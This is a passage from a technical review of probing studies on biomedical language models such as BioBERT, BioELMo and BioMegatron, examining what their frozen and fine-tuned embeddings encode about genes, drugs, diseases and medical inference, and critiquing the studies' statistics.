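Freezing a model stops task training from adding information to it, but a network placed on top can still add some. Entity-recognition systems of the time often fed embeddings to a recurrent network, which read the whole sentence before labeling any word. Given "a daily dose of clonidine", such a network could learn that the word after "dose of" is often a drug, even if the vector for "clonidine" did not mark it as one. Jin and colleagues wanted to know what the vectors themselves contain, so they used a probe with no layer that reads context. Any information it uses about the surrounding sentence must already be in a token's frozen vector.

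The probe's input is a weighted average of the token's vectors from all the model's layers, with weights learned for the task. For BioBERT, this average combines 13 vectors, the initial one and one from each of the twelve layers. The results therefore describe the whole model and can't show at which layer the information appears.

Jin and colleagues also trained BioELMo, a biomedical version of ELMo. ELMo uses two recurrent networks instead of attention. One reads the sentence from left to right, updating a running summary and predicting each next word, and the other does the same from right to left. ELMo also builds a word's starting vector from its letters, so it never splits a word into fragments. BioELMo was trained on 10 million recent PubMed abstracts, which contain 2.46 billion tokens. The word "patients" is the 22nd most common token in that text, but only the 824th in a standard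 general corpus.

BioELMo's developers could not match its training text to BioBERT's because BioBERT was not yet available. They count 7.8 billion tokens in BioBERT's text, general and biomedical together. BioELMo and BioBERT also differ in design, training task and handling of words, so no result can be attributed to any one of these differences. The comparison between BERT and BioBERT is much cleaner, although BioBERT has also had more training overall.

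### Gene names

The entity probe used BC2GM, which has 15,000 training and 5,000 test sentences in which annotators marked gene names. Several feed-forward layers turn each token's vector into a score for every possible tag, such as the start of a gene name or a word outside one. A final layer, a conditional random field, then picks the best consistent sequence of tags. One token's scores can therefore influence its neighbor's tag, but this final layer doesn't take the neighbor's vector as input.

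Averaged over three runs, the probe's F1 was 84.9 with BERT's embeddings, 88.2 with BioBERT's and 88.4 with BioELMo's. General ELMo scored 82.9. Biomedical word2vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, scored 78.5. The gap between BERT and BioBERT was 3.3 points with frozen models but only 1.4 points after fine-tuning (89.2 against 90.6), so fine-tuning apparently supplies much of what BERT's vectors lack.

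A probe with several layers could memorize gene names, and Jin and colleagues did not run Hewitt and Liang's random-label control to check for this. Memorization alone would not obviously favor BioBERT, since both models receive the same tokens, but BioBERT's vectors might make rare names easier to tell apart without separating genes from everything else. The test also covers only one entity type. Wysocki and colleagues later probed finer distinctions on cancer data.

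### Relations between words in two sentences

To probe for relations, Jin and colleagues used MedNLI, the medical inference test. In their example, the premise is that a patient was prescribed antibiotics, and the hypothesis is that the patient has an infection. The premise entails the hypothesis only because antibiotics treat infections, a fact found in neither sentence.

The probe compares every token in the premise with every token in the hypothesis. If pᵢ is the frozen vector of premise token i and hⱼ that of hypothesis token j, it computes R scores for the pair:

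sᵣ(i, j) = pᵢᵀ Wᵣ hⱼ, for r = 1, …, R

Each Wᵣ is a learned matrix. One of them might come to give high scores to a drug paired with a disease it treats, and another to pairs of synonyms. For each r the probe keeps only the highest score anywhere in the two sentences, zᵣ = max sᵣ(i, j), and then computes

P(label) ∝ exp(w_label · z)

where z collects the R maxima and w_label is a learned vector for entailment, contradiction or neither. A strong match between "antibiotics" and "infection" can thus decide the answer by itself.

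The table gives percent accuracy on MedNLI. The last column is for complete systems, in which BERT and BioBERT are fine-tuned and the other embeddings are inputs to a recurrent network.

| Embeddings | Probe, sentences encoded separately | Probe, sentences encoded together | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical word2vec | 71.1 | not applicable | 74.2 |
| ELMo | 69.6 | not applicable | 75.8 |
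| BioELMo | 75.5 | not applicable | 78.2 |
| BERT | 67.6 | 71.0 | 77.8 |
| BioBERT | 70.1 | 73.8 | 81.7 |

With separate sentences, BioBERT leads BERT by 2.5 points. The test set has only 1,422 pairs, which gives each score a sampling error of about ±2.4 points, so this lead is suggestive at best. Word2vec did slightly better than BioBERT even though its vectors ignore context. BioELMo's lead of 5.4 points over BioBERT is too large to attribute to sampling error.

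When BERT takes both sentences as one input, the frozen model's attention can draw on "antibiotics" in one sentence to encode "infection" in the other, before the probe compares them. This raised both BERT's and BioBERT's scores by more than three points. Jin and colleagues do not treat these scores as comparable with BioELMo's, because ELMo reads one sentence at a time, but BioELMo still scored higher. Once they fine-tuned BioBERT, it outscored BioELMo. How well a model's frozen embeddings work with a simple probe is evidently a poor guide to how the model will rank after task training.

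MedNLI is also an imperfect test of medical relations. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Disease Knowledge* (Alghanmi, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2021) found that few of its items require knowledge of diseases and that many depend on recognizing acronyms or paraphrases. Models can often predict the answer from the hypothesis alone. In the paper's test on items that link treatments to diseases, a fine-tuned ClinicalBERT (a version of BioBERT trained further on hospital notes) reached an F1 of 65 from the hypothesis alone and 64 with the premise. Jin and colleagues' probe could have the same weakness, since a matrix Wᵣ can learn to respond to a word in the hypothesis almost regardless of the premise.

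In a stricter test, Alghanmi and colleagues reduced each hypothesis to the disease's name, kept the tested disease out of the training data, and compared each correct disease with ten similar but wrong ones. Fine-tuned BioBERT then beat BERT at inferring diseases from treatments (54 to 45) but not from symptoms (47 to 51, with BioBERT's score varying by 6 points between runs). They suggest this is because Wikipedia has more about symptoms, while research papers have more about treatments and tests. When they chose the wrong diseases at random instead, the biomedical models beat BERT in nearly every category. Biomedical training may therefore teach broad associations more reliably than the differences between similar diseases.

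### The three meanings of ER

Jin and colleagues also looked at the vectors directly, using the abbreviation "ER", which can stand for estrogen receptor (a gene), endoplasmic reticulum (a structure inside cells) or emergency room. They found 124 mentions in 20,000 recent PubMed abstracts, of which 47 meant the gene, 70 the cell structure and 4 the emergency room. Since the abbreviation is the same each time, a model can tell the meanings apart only by using the rest of the text.

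Jin and colleagues plotted each model's vectors for "ER" with t-SNE, a method that arranges long vectors on a flat map so that close neighbors stay close. In BERT's plot, the different meanings of "ER" are scattered almost evenly. BioBERT's plot has two main clusters, one for estrogen receptor and one for endoplasmic reticulum. They judged BioELMo's grouping even clearer.

General ELMo's vectors for "ER" split mainly by whether the term stood inside parentheses, as it does when an author introduces an abbreviation. Jin and colleagues trace this to how ELMo learns. To predict a closing parenthesis after "ER", the left-to-right network must still encode that a parenthesis is open. BERT can fill in a missing closing parenthesis by attending directly to the opening one, so its vector for "ER" doesn't need to encode this.

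The plots support the gene-name result, but Jin and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and for only one abbreviation. t-SNE can also make groups look tighter or further apart than they are, and four mentions of the emergency room are too few to form a cluster. *Deep Contextualized Biomedical Abbreviation Expansion* (2019) mentions a numerical method that researchers had already tried with ELMo on ambiguous words. They averaged the vectors for each known sense and assigned each new occurrence to the nearest average, which worked about as well as the best specialized systems of the time. The same method would have measured how well BERT and BioBERT separate the meanings of "ER".

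### Seventy-eight pairs of words

Jin and colleagues did quantify their results for relations. They read the MedNLI test items labeled as entailment and picked 78 token pairs that strongly suggested that label, such as the blood pressure reading "150/93" with "hypertension", or the brand name "Lasix" with "diuretic". The probe's R scores for a pair form a vector that represents the relation between the two tokens. For each pair, they found the five nearest other pairs and counted how many were of the same type.

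If the neighbors come from the same 78 pairs, a random neighbor of one of the 22 disease–symptom pairs has a 21/77 (27.3%) chance of being another disease–symptom pair. The table compares the results with this chance baseline, all in percent and with the sentences encoded separately.

| Type of pair | Number | Chance | BERT | BioBERT | ELMo | BioELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and symptom | 22 | 27.3 | 37.0 | 38.8 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
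| Disease and drug | 13 | 15.6 | 22.6 | 17.9 | 34.4 | 32.8 |
| Number and what it indicates | 19 | 23.4 | 49.5 | 45.3 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
| Synonyms or close concepts | 24 | 29.9 | 52.8 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 63.6 |
| All | 78 | 25.2 | 42.5 | 42.1 | 53.3 | 57.5 |

BioBERT scored 42.1% overall and BERT 42.5%, so BioBERT did not repeat its clear gain in gene names. It scored barely above chance for diseases and drugs, where pretraining on biomedical text should help most. Encoding the sentences together raised BioBERT to 47.1% and BERT to 43.3%. Jin and colleagues conclude that BioBERT, used as a fixed feature extractor, does not encode biomedical relations effectively compared with BERT.

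That conclusion is stronger than 78 hand-picked pairs can support. They report that BioELMo's lead over ELMo (57.5 to 53.3) is statistically significant, but their test treats each neighbor as a separate observation. The difference is significant if all 1,170 neighbors count (78 pairs, five neighbors, three runs), but not if the three runs count once, which leaves 390. Even 390 is too many, because five neighbors of the same pair are hardly independent.

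The relation vectors also come from the trained probe rather than directly from the language model. The probe learned to recognize entailment, and all 78 pairs suggest entailment, so its training did not reward it for keeping drugs and diseases apart from synonyms. Across the seven sets of embeddings, grouping by type was only loosely correlated with accuracy on these 78 items (0.52), and with seven points that could easily be due to chance. ELMo had the second-best grouping but the lowest accuracy, 62.8%.

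### The cost in general-domain information

Jin and colleagues also ran both probes on general text, to see whether biomedical training had made the embeddings less useful there. On CoNLL 2003, a test of finding names of people, places and the like, BERT had an F1 of 83.6 and BioBERT 83.4, while general ELMo had 84.0 and BioELMo 80.9. They say BioBERT lost so little because it started from BERT's weights and continued to use general text.

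If the same explanation held for general inference, BioBERT would lose only a little there, but it lost more than it gained on MedNLI. On pairs of sentences based on image captions, BioBERT scored 58.8% to BERT's 62.1% with the sentences encoded separately, and 69.9% to BERT's 74.1% with them encoded together.

A lower score from a frozen model may only mean that the information has become harder to extract with a simple probe, in which case fine-tuning should recover it. Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, fine-tuned BERT and BioBERT on the nine tasks of GLUE, a benchmark of general English, and BioBERT did worse on eight. Most of the gaps were modest, such as 83.2 against BERT's 84.0 on a large inference set. On CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, BioBERT scored 37.8 against BERT's 57.8,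 so at least some of the damage remains after fine-tuning.

Arumae and colleagues also showed that developers can avoid most of this cost. They trained RoBERTa further on full biomedical articles, and its average on seven general tasks fell from 88.3 to 84.4. They then repeated the training with a penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for general text:

loss = loss on biomedical text + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

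Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value before biomedical training, Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance for general text, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the general average recovered to 87.9 and the biomedical average rose from 75.7 to 77.3, though nearly all of the biomedical gain came from the BioASQ question-answering set.

### Later tests on frozen models

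Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing Transformers*, compared frozen BERT, BioBERT and PubMedBERT on 2,907 pathology reports from prostate cancer surgery. They used a linear classifier to recover four findings, including the tumor's grade and whether cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue. The average F1 was 0.493 for BERT, 0.477 for BioBERT and 0.494 for PubMedBERT, compared with 0.421 for a BERT with random weights. PubMedBERT's lead of 0.001 over BERT is too small to support Hsu and colleagues' conclusion that its features hold the most useful information. After fine-tuning, BioBERT scored highest of the three, at 0.950, and PubMedBERT lowest, at 0.913, because it did poorly on a rare tumor grade. The frozen result doesn't contradict the gain on individual gene names, because the probe labeled whole reports, which average 471 tokens.

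*Enhancing Biomedical Knowledge Discovery for Diseases* (2024) probed each layer of PubMedBERT for relations, using 601 sentences about Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder. Medical experts had marked whether each sentence links two entities. The probe averaged the token vectors of each entity and passed the combined pair to a linear classifier. Layers 10 and 11 of the twelve gave the best results. The study did not probe a general model the same way, so its results don't show what PubMed training added. The probe also tested whether a sentence states a relation, which a model can often detect from the wording, whereas the antibiotics example requires a fact that neither sentence contains.

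BioELMo's strength as a frozen model may owe something to its training task. In an experiment with French models, Touchent and de la Clergerie inserted an invented medical fact into biomedical documents and trained a probe to detect it from the frozen summary vector. Accuracy was 62.2% for the model trained for a period on next-word prediction and 51.6%, little better than guessing, for the one trained only to fill in missing words. They attribute the gap to next-word prediction giving the model something to learn at every position, while masking does so at only a fraction of them. BioELMo also learned by predicting every word. However, finding one fact in a document of up to 8,192 tokens is very different from recognizing a gene name, and nobody in these studies trained BioELMo's and BioBERT's designs on the same task.

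## Genes, variants, drugs and diseases in BioBERT and BioMegatron

Jin and colleagues' entity probe covered only gene names. Wysocki and colleagues (preprint 2022; *Computational Linguistics*, 2023) tested a wider set of names from cancer genetics. They asked whether BioBERT and BioMegatron separate genes, gene variants, drugs and diseases, and whether the models encode facts that connect them, such as which variants make a tumor resistant to which drugs. They conclude that both models encode biological knowledge and that fine-tuning removes some of it. The models' vectors do separate the four types, but general BERT's vectors do so almost as well, probably because of how the test sentences were worded. The evidence that the models encode facts is weaker and depends on the kind of fact.

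### CIViC and the two tasks

The facts came from CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer), a public database in which contributors summarize published findings about cancer mutations and experts check the summaries. *CIViCdb 2022* reports over 300 contributors and more than 3,200 variants in over 470 genes. Each entry has a grade for the type of evidence: A for a validated association, B for clinical evidence, C for a case study, D for preclinical work and E for an inference. It also has a rating of one to five stars for the curator's confidence.

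One example in the study is T790M, a variant of the gene EGFR. In lung cancer, T790M is associated with resistance to erlotinib, a drug that blocks the protein made from EGFR, and CIViC gives this finding grade A and five stars. A link between T790M and resistance to another drug, osimertinib, in pancreatic cancer has grade C and two stars. A model that encoded these facts would represent T790M as a variant, connect it with EGFR rather than another gene such as KRAS, and associate it with resistance to erlotinib.

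Wysocki and colleagues built two tasks from the CIViC database and fine-tuned the models on each. In the first, the model classifies a short sentence linking two names, such as "Erlotinib is associated with EGFR", as true or false. The pairs join a drug to a gene, a drug to a variant, or a variant to a gene, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each kind. True pairs come from CIViC. False pairs combine random names from the database that never occur together there, so a few may be real associations that no curator has recorded.

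The second task uses quadruples of a variant, a gene, a disease and one or more drugs. The model receives a sentence such as "T790M of EGFR identified in Lung Non-small Cell Carcinoma is associated with Erlotinib" and predicts whether the variant makes the tumor sensitive or resistant to the drug. Every quadruple is genuine. The sentence doesn't give the answer, so the model must rely on pretraining or infer it from similar quadruples in the training set.

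To measure how well a system could do without pretraining, they used a nearest-neighbor classifier as a baseline. It represents each name by a code that only identifies the name, finds the training examples that share the most names with the test example, and gives the majority answer among them. For T790M and gefitinib, a drug similar to erlotinib, those examples might be other quadruples about EGFR in lung cancer.

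Some names nearly always come with the same answer, which makes the tasks easier than they look, so Wysocki and colleagues also made a balanced version of each test set. They counted a name as leaning towards "true" if more than 70% of the training pairs that contain it are true, and towards "false" if fewer than 30% are. They then removed every test pair in which one name leans one way and the other doesn't lean the opposite way. For example, if 16 of the 20 training pairs with erlotinib are true, a test pair with erlotinib stays only if its other name leans towards "false". They applied the same rule to quadruples, with sensitivity and resistance as the two answers. Balancing cut the test pairs from 2,412 to 1,090 and the test quadruples from 897 to 207.

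### Near chance on drugs and genes, better on quadruples

The scores are AUCs (areas under the curve). For pairs, the AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random true pair above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each cell lists the score on the full test set first and the score on the balanced one second.

| Test | Nearest neighbors | BioBERT | BioMegatron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug–variant pairs | 0.771 / 0.486 | 0.834 / 0.590 | 0.847 / 0.642 |
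| Drug–gene pairs | 0.705 / 0.492 | 0.743 / 0.544 | 0.722 / 0.572 |
| Variant–gene pairs | 0.683 / 0.434 | 0.826 / 0.677 | 0.828 / 0.671 |
| Quadruples | 0.878 / 0.753 | 0.898 / 0.806 | 0.905 / 0.826 |

Both models appear to do well on every task when tested on the full test sets, but they perform close to chance on balanced drug–gene pairs. With 396 pairs, the sampling error is about ±0.06, so BioBERT's 0.544 is compatible with chance and BioMegatron's 0.572 is barely above it. Wysocki and colleagues repeated the experiment with cross-validation, training and testing ten times on different parts of the data. The averages for drug–gene pairs were 0.506 and 0.512.

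Both models stay above 0.8 on balanced quadruples, which is the study's best evidence that they encode facts. But the baseline, which has no pretraining, scores 0.753, so most of the gain over 0.5 doesn't require knowledge from PubMed. The models beat the baseline by 0.05 to 0.07 on this test set and by about 0.18 in cross-validation, where the baseline averages 0.655. The cross-validation figure is probably more reliable, because the test set has only 207 quadruples.

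In Wysocki and colleagues' results, the models' largest advantage over the baseline on balanced data is for variant–gene pairs, at about 0.24, and this gap remains the largest in cross-validation. These scores don't support their claim that the advantage is much greater for quadruples than for pairs, or their inference that pretraining helps most with complex relations.

The baseline also differs from the models in ways other than pretraining. It doesn't use the spelling of a name, whereas BioBERT receives fragments of the name and can use the ending that erlotinib and gefitinib share. It also gives every name equal weight, while fine-tuning can train a network to give some names more weight. Fine-tuning a copy of BioBERT with random weights in the same way would have isolated the effect of pretraining, and fine-tuning BERT would have shown what the biomedical text added. Neither was included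 in these two tasks, so the scores can't show that the lead comes from biomedical pretraining.

### Errors that follow a drug's frequency

The models' errors on individual pairs explain much of the drop on balanced data. The error is close to 0 when the model gives the right answer a high probability and close to 1 when it gives it a low one. For drug–variant pairs, Wysocki and colleagues compared BioBERT's error with the number of true training pairs that contained the same drug. Drugs with more of these pairs tended to have lower error on true test pairs (rank correlation −0.75) and higher error on false ones (0.73). For drugs with 15 true training pairs, the error was below 0.1 on true test pairs and above 0.7 on false ones. BioBERT thus classified almost any pair as true if its drug was common in the true training pairs, whatever the variant.

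BioMegatron behaved in nearly the same way, with correlations of −0.69 and 0.68. Genes had a similar effect in variant–gene pairs, where BioBERT's correlations were −0.47 and 0.61. Variants had far less effect in drug–variant pairs, perhaps because few variants occur often enough for the model to learn a bias about them.

Wysocki and colleagues relate this to an imbalance in the literature, since the models also tended to accept pairs containing drugs with many papers in CIViC. They point out that clinicians would gain most from a model on obscure questions, where it does worst. But how they built the data may explain much of the effect. Common drugs recur in the true pairs, while the false pairs were drawn at random, so most pairs with a common drug were true. If each drug had occurred equally often in true and false pairs, its frequency would not have helped the models in fine-tuning. The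 correlations show how readily models learn such a shortcut during fine-tuning. They can't show that pretraining on PubMed had already biased the models towards common drugs, because the drugs that are common in CIViC are probably common in PubMed too.

### Well-established findings

If pretraining had taught the models facts about cancer drugs, they should do best on the well-established ones, which papers repeat most often. Wysocki and colleagues found no correlation between the grade of the evidence and the models' errors on balanced quadruples. Their scores by grade, again as AUCs, are more revealing:

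| Evidence | Nearest neighbors | BioBERT | BioMegatron |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, clinical | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.703 |
| C, case study | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.939 |
| D, preclinical | 0.705 | 0.812 | 0.816 |

Only one grade A quadruple remained after balancing. On clinical evidence and case studies, the pretrained models do little or no better than a baseline that uses no information about the names. Their advantage comes entirely from preclinical findings, where the baseline's errors were significantly larger than either model's. This is evidence against the idea that the models had memorized established treatments. It is more consistent with the models encoding general similarities between drugs and between variants, which would help most where the training set has no close match.

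Sixteen relations in the balanced set had grade A or B and at least four stars. On these, BioBERT had an AUC of 0.75, BioMegatron 0.78 and the baseline 0.75, although the errors listed for the baseline imply about 0.81. Ten of the relations are sensitivity and six are resistance, so each AUC is based on only 60 pairs. BioMegatron's lead over BioBERT amounts to two pairs.

Some individual errors are large. Both models predicted with high confidence that expression of the gene PDCD4 makes lung cancer resistant to paclitaxel, while CIViC records sensitivity (errors of 0.954 and 0.939). BioBERT made a similar mistake about KRAS mutations in pancreatic cancer, which CIViC associates with resistance to erlotinib plus gemcitabine. BioBERT correctly classified the only grade A relation, which concerns the BRAF variant V600E in colorectal cancer and a combination of three drugs, but BioMegatron did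 not. The wording of the test sentences may partly explain BioMegatron's error, because they join all drugs with "and", while CIViC distinguishes drugs given together from drugs given in sequence or as substitutes.

Later work suggests two more reasons to be cautious about these scores. In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) asked ten generative models similar questions without fine-tuning them. Each question described a patient's cancer and mutation and asked whether a proposed drug was suitable. In 312 of the CIViC cases the mutation causes resistance to the drug, and in 418 it causes sensitivity. A model that distinguishes resistance from sensitivity should recommend the drug more often in the sensitivity cases.

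MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, seemed to distinguish drug sensitivity from resistance. Among cases with the same grade of evidence, it recommended the drug 23.0 percentage points more often when the tumor was sensitive. When Ashrafi and Daneshjou compared only cases that also shared a gene, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, which could be chance. MedGemma had mostly learned which genes go with recommended drugs. In the same stricter comparison, the difference was 39.7 points for Claude Opus 5 and 38.9 for GPT-5, both larger models. The balanced set in the BioBERT study limits how well a single name can predict the answer, but it doesn't compare sensitivity and resistance within one gene. Some of the score above 0.8 could therefore also come from learning which genes go with which answers.

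The other reason is that experts disagree about the answers. Ashrafi and Daneshjou checked the resistance cases against OncoKB, a second expert database, which covered 175 of them and confirmed resistance in only 41. Four of the models recommended the drug in at most 2.4% of those 41 cases. Some apparent gaps in BioBERT's and BioMegatron's knowledge may likewise reflect disagreement between databases, particularly on preclinical findings.

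### Probing for entity type

Wysocki and colleagues also ran a simpler test than predicting resistance. They checked whether a linear probe could predict a name's type (gene, variant, drug or disease) from its vector. They passed the test sentences through frozen BERT, BioBERT and BioMegatron, took the vectors from the last layer, and averaged the token vectors in each name. This gave 4,500 vectors from pairs and 3,572 from quadruples. They trained the probes on 20% of the vectors and used the rest for validation and testing.

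They trained 50 probes on each set of vectors, each with a different penalty on complexity. If A is the probe's matrix, with one row per type and one column per number in the vector, the penalty uses its nuclear norm:

‖A‖∗ = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₖ

The σ's are the singular values of A, which measure how strongly it responds to vectors along each of its independent directions. With four types there are at most four of them. Training then minimizes

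loss = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖A‖∗

where hᵢ is the vector of name i, tᵢ is its correct type, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large λ forces the probe to make do with fewer or weaker directions. The number of directions, called the rank, would be a more obvious measure of complexity, but with four types it can take only a handful of values. *Probe-Ably*, the software behind these probes, uses the nuclear norm because it varies more finely, as *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) explains. Training 50 probes shows whether one model's vectors beat another's at every level of complexity or only when the probe is powerful enough to do much of the work itself.

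Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Pareto Probing* and also showed its limits. They found that if simplicity is all that matters, codes that only identify a word look better than BERT's vectors for predicting parts of speech. On easy tasks like this, a word's identity almost determines the answer, and these codes make the identity trivial to read. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend harder tasks. Entity type is similarly easy to predict from a word's identity, since erlotinib is always a drug.

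Wysocki and colleagues also trained each probe on random labels to measure selectivity, or how much easier the real labels are to learn. Selectivity was above zero for all the models, which they take as evidence that BioBERT and BioMegatron encode the types. BioMegatron's vectors gave better results on quadruples than BERT's or BioBERT's.

A second analysis used labels only at the end. The researchers reduced the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, which has the same purpose as t-SNE, and used a clustering program to find dense groups. A cluster's homogeneity is the share of its most common type, so a cluster of 40 drugs and 10 genes scores 0.8. The table also includes the fine-tuned models.

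| Model | Pairs, average | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.883 | 0.996, and 0.599 in one mixed cluster |
| BioBERT | 0.940 | 0.998, and 0.793 in one mixed cluster |
| BioMegatron | 0.911 | 1.000, and 0.773 in one mixed cluster |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 0.726 | 0.990, and 0.514 in one mixed cluster |
| BioMegatron, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.380 in one large mixed cluster |

Before fine-tuning, BioBERT scores 0.057 higher than BERT on pairs. On quadruples, all three models separate names by type almost perfectly, except in one cluster that mixes genes and variants. General BERT's training text included Wikipedia, which covers some of these drugs and diseases, but the model is unlikely to have learned the types of hundreds of rare variants and experimental drugs well enough to reach 0.996.

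The sentence pattern offers a simpler explanation. In every quadruple, the variant comes first, the gene follows "of", the disease follows "identified in", and the drugs come last. A BERT-type model's vector for a name reflects the name's position and the words around it, so the vector would reveal the type of even an invented name in the same place. The results for pairs support this explanation. The pattern indicates type less reliably in pairs, because a variant can come first (before a gene) or second (after a drug), and all three models sorted names by type less cleanly there. BioMegatron's clusters also partly separated names by the kind of pair they came from (homogeneity 0.708), which is a property of the sentence rather than the name.

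Random labels don't rule out this shortcut, because a probe can't use position to predict them either. An easy test would be to change the order of the names, or put every name into the same neutral sentence, and see whether the types still separate. The entity-type result shows that the vectors contain the type of each name *in these sentences*, but not how much of that information comes from what the model learned about the name.

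### Biological clusters and shared spelling

Wysocki and colleagues also clustered whole pairs and quadruples, using the final vector of the start marker in the fine-tuned models. They chose by eye how finely to divide the clusters. BioMegatron's quadruples fell into six groups, several of which made biological sense:

- 21 quadruples about colorectal cancer, mostly with the genes BRAF, EGFR or KRAS
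- 11 about the drug vemurafenib, nine of them in melanoma and ten of them cases of resistance
- 30 that combine the gene KIT, a tumor of the digestive tract called GIST, and the drugs imatinib or sunitinib
- 22 about the gene ABL and its fusions with the gene BCR

Doctors treat GIST with imatinib first and sunitinib second, and both drugs act on KIT. But all 30 sentences in that group also contain the words "KIT" and "gastrointestinal stromal tumor", so a program that only counted shared words would group them too. The same is true of the vemurafenib and colorectal groups. Without a comparison to such a program, the clusters are weak evidence of biological knowledge.

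BioBERT's quadruples formed less tidy groups. In the two small groups the study lists in full, Wysocki and colleagues saw no clear pattern of genes, diseases or drugs. However, all ten quadruples in one group and eight of the eleven in the other are cases of resistance. Some grouping by resistance is to be expected, because fine-tuning trained this vector to predict it.

One group of variant–gene pairs is harder to explain by wording. BioBERT placed 11 pairs with the genes PIK3CA and ERBB3 in one cluster, and neither gene occurred in any other cluster. The two names have nothing obvious in common, but the genes take part in the same signaling pathways. The grouping could reflect something BioBERT learned from PubMed, although it is a single case among several clusters that the researchers examined for meaning. BioBERT also classified all 11 pairs as true, when four were false.

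Another cluster came from a naming convention. When two genes fuse in a tumor, the variant's name joins both of theirs, as in "CD74-NRG1", so the spelling shows that a pair such as CD74-NRG1 and NRG1 is true. BioBERT grouped 19 pairs of this general kind, 14 of them with fusions, and gave each a probability above 0.96 of being true. BioMegatron grouped 16 of the same pairs and gave them probabilities just as high.

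Three of the 19 pairs in BioBERT's fusion cluster were false. Two of these match a fusion with a gene whose name differs by one digit from part of the fusion's name: ETV6-NTRK2 with NTRK1, and NTRK1-TRIM63 with NTRK2. Both models accepted both pairs, as one would expect if they were matching strings loosely. Wysocki and colleagues call the cluster an artifact of the dataset. It also affects the scores, because the models beat the baseline by most on variant–gene pairs, and the baseline has no access to spelling. But the cluster contains only 19 of the 276 balanced pairs, so it can't account for the whole lead.

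Fusions also explain why genes and variants appear together in one cluster in the entity-type analysis. The variant and the gene share tokens in a sentence that begins "KIAA1549-BRAF of BRAF", for example, and all three frozen models gave such names similar vectors.

### What fine-tuning does to the vectors

The fine-tuned models separate entity types less well than the originals. On pairs, average homogeneity fell from 0.940 to 0.726 for BioBERT and from 0.911 to 0.758 for BioMegatron. BioBERT's probing accuracy and selectivity also fell after fine-tuning, and even BERT's vectors did better than the fine-tuned model's. BioMegatron's probing results declined only slightly on pairs and almost not at all on quadruples.

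Wysocki and colleagues conclude that BioMegatron keeps its knowledge better than BioBERT. Yet on quadruples its vectors ended up in one large cluster with a homogeneity of only 0.380, the worst figure in the study. Probing and clustering can disagree because a linear probe can detect entity type from a few directions among BioMegatron's 1,024, even if those directions contribute little to the distances between vectors, which clustering depends on. Fine-tuned BioMegatron probably still contained the entity types, but they no longer dominated the arrangement of its vectors.

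The training also did little to keep them prominent. Every quadruple has the same types in the same places, so knowing that erlotinib is a drug doesn't help predict resistance. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, was more than three times as high for quadruples as for pairs. That alone could explain why the quadruple vectors became more mixed.

The choice of layer may exaggerate the loss too. During fine-tuning, the output depended only on the start marker's final vector, so the final vectors of the names could change without affecting any prediction. The start marker's final vector is computed using the names' vectors from the layer below, which the study did not probe. In general-domain models, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found that fine-tuning mostly changes the top few layers and doesn't erase linguistic information.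 *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found the largest changes in later layers, using newer models. If BioBERT is similar, its lower layers may have kept the entity types intact.

The effect of fine-tuning on the vectors also depends on the training goal. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned BioBERT to produce useful embeddings, and its measure of how well they separate different meanings rose from 0.051 to 0.302. Hsu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on pathology reports made the vectors sparser and grouped the reports by label, and that this grouping emerged faster in models with biomedical pretraining. In both studies, as one would expect, fine-tuning strengthened the distinctions that the task rewarded, whereas the CIViC tasks did not reward entity type.

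Fine-tuning can also fail on rare classes. The tumor grade that pulled down PubMedBERT's score on the pathology reports occurred in only 3% of them. Hsu and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they sampled MedNLI to make some answers rare. PubMedBERT beat a clinical version of BioBERT when the answers were equally common but lost to it when their frequencies were very unequal. Hsu and colleagues suggest that general text in pretraining protects against overfitting to rare classes. The pathology results alone can't establish this, because each model had only three training runs and scores varied widely between them. General BERT also did poorly on the same tumor grade.

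In *Explaining the Effectiveness of Multi-Task Learning for Efficient Knowledge Extraction*, Sehanobish, Sandora and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned separate copies of PubMedBERT to grade different spinal problems in radiology reports, such as slipped discs and a narrowed spinal canal. They then compared the copies layer by layer with centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same examples and equals 1 for a perfect match. Values ranged from about 0.86 to 1.0 among models for the same part of the spine, which seems at first to show that fine-tuning leaves a biomedical model largely unchanged.

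These figures compare fine-tuned models with each other, while the CIViC study compared models before and after fine-tuning. The results don't conflict, because two copies of PubMedBERT could lose the same information and still match closely. Sehanobish and colleagues warn that the similarity values may be high simply because the copies started from the same weights and trained for only a few rounds. Similarity was much lower between less related tasks, such as compression of the spinal cord in the neck and pinched nerves in the lower back.

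They also found that training increasingly moved most weights in compatible directions for different tasks, but the agreement was slight. The average cosine similarity between the directions was at most 0.013, where 1 would mean they were identical. One PubMedBERT trained on all the tasks for a region did about as well as separate models. On lower-back reports, its F1 scores were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.82, 0.83 and 0.81 for the separate models. Closely related tasks can evidently share one set of vectors, even if fine-tuning has changed those vectors since pretraining.

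## Distances between terms: synonyms, similarity and hierarchy

A vector can encode that hydroxychloroquine is a drug, as the entity-type probes found for other names, without encoding that "Plaquenil" is a brand name for the same drug. Researchers look for such relations in the distances between vectors. In models that have only been pretrained, these distances reflect meaning poorly. Further training on medical databases improves them greatly, partly by adding information and partly by rearranging information the models already contained.

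### Cosine similarity and crowded vectors

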